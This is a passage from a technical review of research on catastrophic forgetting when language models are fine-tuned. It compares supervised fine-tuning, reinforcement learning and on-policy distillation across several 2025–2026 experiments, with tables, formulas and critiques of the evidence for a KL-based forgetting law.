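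They also fine-tuned a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network. The student matched its teacher on both tasks, within noise. This experiment also used only the toy task, but Chen and colleagues found less forgetting in language models after SFT on answers from a GRPO-trained model.

The remaining experiment used the language model and the chemistry questions. RL differs from SFT in two ways: it trains on the model's own current answers, and it pushes down the probability of wrong ones. The team separated these features with four training objectives:

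| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training, sampled afresh | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and fine-tunes only on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, with less forgetting and a smaller KL than SimPO, which behaved much like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain RL's advantage here.

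The table has no row for a model trained on answers it generated once, before training began. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show whether the benefit comes from using the model's own text or from refreshing that text as the model changes.

Both toy experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it. They also suggest that ordinary SFT can teach a new skill with no more forgetting than RL caused, if the training text comes from a model that solved the task while staying close to the original. If the text comes from an unrelated model, the student also learns that model's arbitrary preferences among correct answers.

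### What the convergence theorem covers

To explain why RL stays close, Shenfeld and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of it. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $P^*$ the set of always-correct distributions, and $\Pi$ the set of distributions the model can represent. Training then converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

which is the nearest always-correct model in reverse KL. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a reward of 0 or 1. $\Pi$ must be an exponential family, such as a softmax with freely adjustable logits, in which every model gives every answer some probability. $\Pi$ must also contain an always-correct model. Finally, each round of training must fit the current model's correct answers exactly, or with errors that have a finite sum over all rounds.

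Two of these conditions conflict if taken literally. A model that gives every answer some probability will sometimes give a wrong one, so it cannot always be correct. The theorem makes sense as a statement about a limit that training approaches. Even then, as the A/B/C example showed, ordinary gradient steps can lead to a model near $\pi^\dagger$ but not to $\pi^\dagger$ itself.

The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. When a model nearly stops giving some correct answers, forward KL rises much more than reverse KL. Proving that RL minimises reverse KL therefore doesn't prove that it minimises forward KL, which is the quantity in the forgetting law, although both predicted forgetting well in the toy task.

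Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy networks and language models of moderate size. They also cannot explain why a shift on one task should harm another, but they found a clue in the toy task. The training steps that changed ParityMNIST outputs most were also more closely aligned with the direction that increases error on FashionMNIST.

### Weaker correlations in later experiments

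Other teams have found a weaker relationship. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across the models, methods and datasets they tested.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learned new facts from documents. They compared standard fine-tuning with several variants and with distillation, but not with RL. For each model and set of documents, they correlated KL per token on the training documents with the loss on two benchmarks. The law predicts that these correlations will be positive.

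| Model | Training documents | IFEval | Hard MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The results don't confirm the law in this setting, but they are too noisy to refute it.

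*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) compares 27 trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each taught by a copy of itself with extra information in its prompt. The rank correlation between reverse KL and the change in accuracy on earlier tasks was −0.19 when KL was measured per token and −0.48 when it was measured per answer. Both signs agree with the law, since more divergence went with lower accuracy, but the correlation was much stronger per answer. The two measures can rank models differently because average answer length ranged from 5 to 622 tokens. One model had 4.10 nats per token but only 20.6 per answer, while another had 0.09 per token and 40.4 per answer. Accuracy on earlier tasks never changed by more than 3.0 points on average, so there was little forgetting to predict.

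Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions and found that the RL version kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT version, even though its forward KL from the original model was larger. They measured KL on the old tasks, whereas the law concerns KL on the new task, so this isn't a direct counterexample. Their RL run also continued from the fine-tuned model instead of starting from the original.

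They propose that RL preserves the network's internal circuits. By their measure, the RL model kept about 68% of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in the original model's circuit, compared with 52% for SFT. But they identified these circuits using chemistry questions, so the figures don't measure what happened to the circuits behind the forgotten skills.

Training on fresh samples doesn't guarantee retention either. Luo and colleagues found that RL caused forgetting of earlier tasks in a sequence of image-and-text tasks, and they argue that KL on the current task can predict forgetting only when old and new prompts are similar. In another sequence of tasks, Wang and colleagues found that self-distillation on the model's own fresh samples caused more forgetting than GRPO.

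### Fine-tuning with gentler settings

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) presents the strongest challenge to RL's advantage. It argues that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from high learning rates and large batches. Developers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, which can cause far more forgetting than settings that score almost as well. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on tool use, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but left scores on earlier abilities 9.27 points higher. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, gentler SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

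Shenfeld and colleagues partly guarded against this objection by comparing the best trade-offs from many settings, but the two teams' chemistry results still conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT could not reach high accuracy without substantial forgetting, even in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the same chemistry benchmark, with a model of the same size, Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 on average across nine earlier abilities. Choosing settings for the chemistry score alone would have added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 to the forgetting. The teams used different benchmarks for forgetting and different ranges of settings, and no experiment has yet isolated the cause of the disagreement.

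Gentler settings did not always work. On questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise for SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model must train on its own fresh text to avoid forgetting. They are compatible with the forgetting law, since a lower learning rate may leave the model closer to the original, but Joshi and colleagues did not test that explanation. They tracked changes in the weights and the loss on the new task, and neither distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones. Weight changes were also a weak predictor in Shenfeld and colleagues' table. The loss on the new task reflects divergence from the demonstrations, not from the original model, so it could not be used to test the law.

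### Which abilities suffer, and a possible mechanism

Old skills decline unevenly, and a single KL figure for the new task cannot show which ones will decline. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the decline came from tasks in which the model writes its own answer, such as code, mathematics and instruction following, while multiple-choice scores held fairly steady. In Davion and Rui's experiments, the largest losses were 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.1 on HumanEval, while MMLU changed by at most 0.21.

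Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest this happened because fine-tuning may have moved the models back towards their pretrained state. Instruction following, mathematics and code had improved most after pretraining, when developers turned a raw text predictor into an assistant. The correlation between a skill's earlier improvement and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of their four models, and 0.56 for the fourth.

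Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer a possible mechanism for the harm. They analyse a simple classifier that outputs one of $2M$ tokens, half meaning "yes" and half meaning "no". Tokens with the same meaning differ only in style. The teacher is always right but uses some styles more often than others.

Suppose the classifier starts with no preference among styles. One average step of SFT shifts the weights for token $a$, outside the direction that determines the right answer, by

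$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher chooses $a$ among tokens with the same meaning, and $\mu$ is the average input of the new task. The teacher's favourite tokens therefore score higher on inputs that resemble that average. If the teacher's preference is stronger among the "yes" tokens, its favourite "yes" can overtake every "no" token on a borderline input where "no" is correct. RL rewards all correct tokens equally, so it creates no such preference.

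Liang and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy on an old task makes errors on it during an initial stretch of SFT, but stays perfect under RL. The proof assumes exact average updates, a non-zero $\mu$, a teacher whose preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, and old and new tasks that share a rule for the right answer. ParityMNIST doesn't meet the last two conditions, because its arbitrary labels were equally lopsided for odd and even digits and its old task was recognising clothes. The proof shows that a teacher's harmless-looking preferences can cause forgetting, but not that they caused it in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

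## A model's own samples against a fixed teacher: the Qwen3 experiments

In October 2025, Thinking Machines used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own answers, and the model became worse at following instructions. This suggests that SFT can cause forgetting even when it doesn't teach a model another writer's preferences. The team recommends on-policy distillation instead, in which the model still writes the text but a frozen teacher scores it.

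### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines built the method on ordinary RL code. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples answers to a batch of prompts, usually 64 prompts with four answers each. The program stores the log-probability that the student gave each token.
2. The program runs the frozen teacher over the same text and reads off the log-probability that the teacher gives each token. The teacher generates nothing itself.
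3. Each token receives a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The updated student writes the next batch.

In symbols, the reward for the token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the example about Australia's capital, the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and the student gave it 0.60. If the student samples "Canberra", the reward is $\ln 1.5 = +0.41$. If it samples "Sydney", which the teacher gave 0.07 and the student 0.30, the reward is −1.46.

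These updates reduce the reverse KL from student to teacher. At a given prefix, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} + 1\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\right]$$

The 1 contributes nothing on average, because the student's probabilities always sum to 1. The logarithm is the reward with its sign reversed, so raising the expected reward at each prefix lowers the divergence there. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) includes the same derivation.

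The method treats the prefixes as fixed, so each token's update depends on its own reward and not on those of later tokens. The exact gradient of the reverse KL over whole answers would include those later rewards, but Thinking Machines found that including them did not improve performance. Leaving them out also lets the student train on unfinished answers, whereas RL with a reward for correctness needs complete ones.

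In one of the team's examples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and it did the arithmetic without considering that ice melts. A much larger Qwen3 teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A reward for correctness would have marked the whole response wrong without showing where the reasoning failed.

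The same example points to a weakness in the teacher's feedback. The teacher's probabilities depend on everything the student has already written, so after a long run of errors it may assign high probability to further errors. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the teacher's supervision gets worse later in the student's text. A student can also score well by copying the teacher's mistakes. Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher assigns high probability to, but that behaviour is only as good as the teacher's standards.

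The student also learns only from tokens it samples. If it has never seen a company's documents, it will almost never write the facts in them, so the teacher has nothing to reward. The team therefore used SFT to introduce new material, then on-policy distillation to refine behaviour.

### Generalised distillation in 2023

The method addresses the compounding errors of students that train only on a teacher's text. Agarwal and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for language models in 2023, drawing on imitation learning. Their generalised knowledge distillation, or GKD, minimises

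$$(1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\big[D(x,y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of training answers that the student writes, and $D(x,y)$ is the average divergence between the teacher's and student's token distributions over the answer $y$. The developer can use forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture as the divergence. GKD compares full distributions, not just the probabilities of the sampled token.

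The 2023 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All had already undergone SFT on the task. Averaged over the three student sizes, the gain over the starting point with on-policy GKD was 2.1 times the gain with the usual distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic problems. In summarisation, the smallest student learned more from on-policy GKD with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries than from offline distillation with the full dataset.

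No divergence was best for every task. Reverse KL worked best for general instruction tuning, whereas mixtures of forward and reverse KL did better in translation. In summarisation, moving from forward towards reverse KL made the student's outputs less varied. These comparisons measured how well the students learned but did not test what they forgot.

### Qwen3-32B trained on its own answers

To test self-training, Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of chat and instruction-following data. The team sampled at temperature 1 with no other changes, then ran SFT on the same model with those answers. Since the model had written the data, its expected KL divergence from the data was zero at the start. Its IFEval score still fell at every practical learning rate. Reducing the learning rate steadily to zero stopped the score from falling indefinitely,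 but it did not recover before training ended.

Qwen3-8B also lost some instruction-following ability when trained only on its own chat answers. In other 2026 tests, however, several models lost little after SFT on their own chat answers.

The Qwen3-32B result is surprising because the usual causes are absent. There was no other writer whose style the model could pick up, no new skill competing with old ones, and no filter changing the distribution, so the explanation has to come from the training process.

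### How unbiased samples can move a model

The average effect of the first training step is zero. For answers sampled from the model's own distribution $\pi_0$, the expected gradient at the starting weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\nabla \log \pi_0(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi_0(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A finite batch can still move the model, even though its samples are unbiased. Suppose a model answers A or B with equal probability, and its only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A. A batch of four samples has two of each answer three times in eight. If it has three As and one B, one step on the batch's average gradient, with a learning rate of 1, raises the log-odds by 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The model then answers A 56.2% of the time, and its forward KL from the original is 0.008 nats.

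What happens next depends on the source of the training signal:

| Training signal for the next step | Average push on A at 56.2% | Push if the model were still at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled earlier from the original | −0.062 | Zero on average, but random in each batch |
| Answers sampled from the current model | 0 | Zero on average, but random in each batch |
| Current model's answers, scored by the frozen original | −0.062 | Exactly zero for every sample |

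Thinking Machines offers its explanation only as a possibility. Every finite batch differs slightly from the model's distribution, so training on it moves the model away from its original state. The data then come from an earlier version of the model, which makes training off-policy, and errors accumulate over long answers as they do in other off-policy training. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps generating new text while the teacher stays fixed, so the student converges on the teacher's behaviour.

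The A/B example supports the first part of this account, because the random batch did move the model. But old samples do not push the model further away on average. They still represent the original distribution, so they pull it back, as the first row of the table shows. The drift continues because each new batch adds more noise. For small steps of plain gradient descent on fresh samples from the original, the noise and the pull balance when the expected divergence is about

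$$\frac{\eta\, \mathrm{tr}(F)}{4B}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ the sum of the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix $F$ from the discussion of KL. A lower learning rate therefore leaves the model closer to the original. This is consistent with the experiment, in which a falling learning rate stopped the decline. The pull is weak for weight changes that barely affect the model's probabilities, so those changes take a long time to reverse, and training can end first. The formula is only a rough guide, because developers usually train language models with optimisers that rescale the gradients, which can make steps consisting of pure noise larger.

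Old samples are also limited in long answers because they correct the model only after prefixes that the original model wrote. If the changed model starts to produce different prefixes, nothing in the dataset corrects what it writes next. On-policy distillation does correct the student after these new prefixes. Sampling noise must have started the drift in Qwen3-32B, since soft targets from the same model would have produced no update. The team reported no experiment that separated the effect of sampling noise from that of old prefixes, so it is unclear whether the old prefixes then made the damage worse.

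For the same reason, the comparison with on-policy distillation is trivial if the student has not yet changed. If a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B scored Qwen3-32B's answers, every reward would be zero and the model would not change. The method's value for preserving abilities depends on how it performs after other training has changed the model.

The teacher must also stay fixed or change only slowly. If the teacher is always the student's latest version, it cannot return the student to earlier behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such a teacher, given a worked example in its prompt, made training diverge. A frozen teacher kept training stable, but the student learned less than it did from a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's.

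### Restoring instruction following in Qwen3-8B

Thinking Machines ran a more informative test while building an assistant with knowledge of the company's internal documents. The team measured that knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction following with IFEval.

| Model | Internal knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
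| After SFT on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge score but lowered its IFEval score by 40 points. For the mixed run, Qwen3-8B wrote the chat answers before training began. Making at least 30% of the data chat preserved most of the model's instruction following, but no share preserved all of it. Answers from Qwen3-8B worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which suggests that closeness to the original model mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote the answers. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its earlier abilities.

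In the last stage, the student answered Tulu 3 chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B scored its tokens as a frozen teacher. This stage used no documents. The student regained four of the six points it had lost on IFEval, and its knowledge score rose by five points, which the team describes as positive transfer from chat ability to knowledge. A likely reason is that the knowledge test also requires the model to answer questions well, and the team had seen training on raw documents harm that skill.

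Distilling on chat prompts, rather than on questions about the documents, protected the new knowledge. The teacher had the skill the student needed on chat prompts, but it could answer almost nothing about the documents, so on those questions its scores would have pulled the student back towards wrong answers. Distilling from a frozen copy of the original model preserves whatever the original does on the prompts used, including its wrong answers.

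The experiment does not show how much damage the method can repair. The team reported distillation only for the 70/30 model, which had kept most of its instruction following, and not for the model that had fallen to 45%. With IFEval's 541 prompts, a score near 83% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each prompt is scored as a whole. That error is small relative to the 40-point loss but not to the four-point recovery.

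There was also no matching run in which the damaged model had further SFT on the original's chat answers, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery came from the frozen teacher and how much from the student's own text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on the effect of using the student's own text. A 3-billion-parameter student learned from a frozen 7-billion-parameter teacher that had safety instructions in its prompt. Training on the student's text left its score on an unrelated medical test about 4 points higher than off-policy distillation did.

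### Learning at a tenth of the cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, contains the best-known result for on-policy distillation. The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from larger models (off-policy distillation). They then trained one copy of this model with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming prompts.

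| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | – |
| With RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a larger gain than RL with a tenth of the GPU hours. The student also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, even though its training prompts covered only mathematics and programming. The Qwen team argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because pass@64 rose after distillation but not after RL. However, the two 2024 AIME exams have 30 questions in total, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% represents one more question solved. On the 2025 exams, pass@64 also rose by one question.

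These results are mainly evidence of efficient learning, not of retention. Neither method lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test. But the comparison doesn't include instruction following, the skill that SFT damaged in the Thinking Machines experiments. Distillation also had an advantage over RL because it learned from a stronger model that could already solve the problems.

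Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 update steps, compared with 70 for RL. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the team estimated that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. They attribute the difference to the amount of feedback, since an RL reward scores each answer once and a teacher scores every token. RL also has to discover good strategies by trial and error, whereas the student only had to copy them.

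The student could even learn from a single prompt. After 20 training steps on 5,120 answers to one calculus problem, the base model roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. With RL, repeating a prompt often teaches a model to memorise the final answer, but a teacher's token probabilities also carry information about how to work through the problem, which the student can apply to others.

### When the student's own text is not enough

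Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *OPDArena* that on-policy distillation can also cause forgetting. They trained several Qwen base models on mathematics with SFT or RL, then used each one as a frozen teacher for a fresh copy of its original base model. Other students learned from larger base models. The table gives the score changes for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points, on five mathematics tests and seven tests of other abilities.

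| Training | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.79 | −4.50 |
| RL | +6.48 | +0.23 |
| On-policy distillation from the SFT model | +2.21 | −2.72 |
| On-policy distillation from the RL model | +6.17 | −0.24 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B-Base | −1.91 | −2.70 |

In all three distillation runs, the student trained on its own fresh text and the teacher stayed frozen. The student lost almost nothing when it learned from the RL model, but more than 2.5 points with either of the other teachers. Qwen3-8B-Base was better than the student at both mathematics and the other abilities, so the loss with that teacher did not come from learning from a weaker model. Its probabilities differed from the student's in many ways unrelated to mathematics, and Xu and colleagues suggest that copying those differences changed the student's behaviour on other tasks.

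A frozen teacher therefore protects old abilities only if its behaviour is close to the original model's. The original Qwen3-8B was an ideal teacher for restoring instruction following because the aim was to recover that model's behaviour.

The same experiments are also relevant to the forgetting law. Xu and colleagues measured how far each model's token probabilities had shifted, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded, symmetric variant of KL. Forgetting was more consistently associated with shifts on the other tasks than with shifts on mathematics.

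### Earlier checkpoints as teachers in 2026 models

Developers usually train a large model in stages, and later stages can weaken skills from earlier ones. In Qwen3-32B, for example, two later stages raised the score on IFEval from 73.0% to 85.0% but lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 83.8% to 81.4%. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

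The Chinese developer Z.ai used on-policy distillation to undo such losses in GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) describes successive RL stages for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use, then a final stage of "on-policy cross-stage distillation". The final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers, and each teacher's prompts come from its own RL training set. The log-probability gap between teacher and student replaces the usual GRPO score. Computing this gap doesn't require comparing several answers to the same prompt, so training needs only one answer per prompt, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage.

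NVIDIA uses a frozen copy of the student during training, instead of repairing the damage afterwards. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the Super model learns from several specialised teachers. Each prompt goes to the relevant specialist or, if there is none, to a "self-anchor", a copy of the student's starting checkpoint. The anchor gives no signal while the student still matches it, and pulls the student back once it departs. It receives 5% of the prompts in the first distillation stage and 10% in the second. At the start of the second stage, the newly trained student replaces the original checkpoint as the anchor.

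These reports show that developers use the method, but a controlled experiment gives better evidence that it preserves skills. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter student and five expert models trained from it, in logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following. When the student learned from one expert after another, its final average over 14 benchmarks was 6.2 points lower than when it learned from all five together. The student trained on its own freshly generated text throughout, so doing this was not enough by itself to prevent forgetting.

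Qiu then added prompts from earlier subjects to each stage, using a frozen copy of the student from the end of the previous stage to teach the student on those prompts. With a fixed number of training steps on these prompts for each earlier subject, this recovered 5.8 of the 6.2 points. A final repair stage similar to GLM-5's, with every saved checkpoint as a teacher, recovered 5.9, a difference within the noise. The first method needs only one saved model, but the total number of extra training steps grows with the square of the number of stages, and the student scored lower on the newest subject than it did with fewer of these steps.

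Qiu also tested merging the weights of all five experts, with no further training, for cases where all the experts are still available. Merging them at the end with a method called TIES beat every distilled student by more than 3 points. The conditions favoured merging, because each expert's weights differed from the student's by at most 0.5% of their overall size.

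## Own answers generated once or refreshed: the Princeton experiments

On-policy distillation protects old abilities only if a suitable frozen teacher is available. Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much the training text can protect them without such a teacher. *Retaining by Doing* (posted October 2025, ICML 2026) compares training on a larger model's answers with training on the model's own answers, which were generated once, refreshed at the start of each pass through the data, or refreshed at every step.

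### Four sources of text

The team trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion). Each run taught one task: following IFEval-style instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each task had between 10,000 and 13,000 training prompts. The team measured forgetting as the average drop on five other tests: the two tasks left out of training, MATH, and the safety sets WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

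| Source of training text | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A larger model | SFT on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B |
| Own answers, generated once | The original model answers each prompt five times, then SFT on all the correct answers |
| Own answers, refreshed | SFT on new answers that the current model writes at the start of each pass |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO with five new answers per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and a KL penalty |

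The printed results for the two larger models compare only RL with SFT on the larger model's answers. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other scores rose on average.

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
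| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Wolfe interprets these results as a trade-off in which SFT does better on the trained task and RL does better elsewhere. The IFEval results fit this interpretation, since SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO with both models, but on Countdown GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT, with no forgetting.

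SFT also made the model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B started with a win rate of 41.6%. After SFT on the three tasks, its win rates were 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%. After RL, they were all between 41% and 44%.

Chen and colleagues included the safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety training, but they reported the results only as part of the average drop, so readers can't tell from their figures how much each method reduced safety. If both safety scores fell by ten points and the other three tests held steady, the average drop would be four points. GRPO's average drops were near zero, which makes a large loss of safety less likely, though gains on other tests could have offset one.

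### Frozen answers and fresh ones

For the two small models, the team reported the drops for own answers generated once and the forward KL from the original model on the trained task. Each cell shows the drop in points, followed by the KL in nats.

| Model | Trained task | Own answers, once | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
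| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Training a model on its own answers, generated once, caused forgetting of up to 34.6 points. Forgetting was less severe than with the larger model's answers in three of the six comparisons and more severe in the other three. The average drop was about 17 points with the model's own answers, 21 with the larger model's and half a point with GRPO.

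This is a poor result for text drawn from the nearest always-correct distribution, the target that gave the best trade-off in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task. But the language models trained on at most five samples per prompt, usually twice, so they were fitting those particular answers as well as the distribution they came from.

Refreshing the answers removed most of the forgetting. In tests with both Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, SFT on answers regenerated at the start of each pass caused little or no forgetting. Accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of SFT on the larger model's answers. The first pass is the same with or without refreshing, so the benefit must come from later passes.

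In those later passes, refreshed answers come from the current model and are also new, whereas frozen answers are repeated. The comparison has no run in which the *original* model wrote new answers for every pass, so it can't separate the effect of staleness from that of repetition. Repetition could well be the cause, since new samples from the original model would, on average, pull the student back towards it.

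Refreshing the answers may also help the model learn the task. If the original model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, five samples include a correct answer only 41% of the time, and otherwise the filter removes the problem. Once the model solves it on half of its attempts, five samples include a correct answer 97% of the time. Refreshing can therefore add harder problems that a frozen dataset would leave out.

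The student's training text can be generated in advance. Chen and colleagues also saved the answers from a GRPO run and used them for ordinary SFT. The resulting model gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than the GRPO model.

### Other explanations

RL differs from SFT in more than its source of text, so the team removed its other features one at a time. Without the KL penalty, GRPO showed a similar balance of gain and drop in every setting except the Llama models trained on IFEval. The penalty is therefore not the main reason RL forgets less, although it may matter in some cases.

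The team also tried REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not score answers relative to a group. Song Lai and colleagues had proposed that this relative scoring protects old skills. REINFORCE forgot little in most settings, which counts against the proposal, but it often learned much less too. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown is a fairer test because REINFORCE and SFT produced similar gains, of 11.9 and 10.4 points. SFT caused a 29.2-point drop in old skills there, while REINFORCE caused none.

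The learning rate is harder to dismiss, because the small models trained at $10^{-4}$, twenty times the rate for the larger ones. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to $10^{-5}$ for SFT on the model's own answers, generated once, forgetting decreased, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task even after ten passes. Joshi and colleagues, who searched more widely for gentle settings, found several cases where models trained with SFT learned nearly as much with little forgetting. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports a pattern that fits both results. In Qwen models trained to classify images, GRPO caused little forgetting at every setting, while forgetting under SFT depended heavily on the learning rate. Fresh text may make training more tolerant of aggressive settings, but it may not be the only way to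 avoid forgetting.

### KL and forgetting across methods

Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting comes from the 18 runs on the small models, and is weaker than the forgetting law would suggest. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop for every model and task. But when the two kinds of SFT are compared, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six pairs. For example, when Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU, using its own answers led to a KL of 3.0 nats and a drop of 14.0 points, while using the larger model's answers led to a KL of 9.2 nats and a drop of 11.9 points. Some of the gaps are small, however, and the team estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

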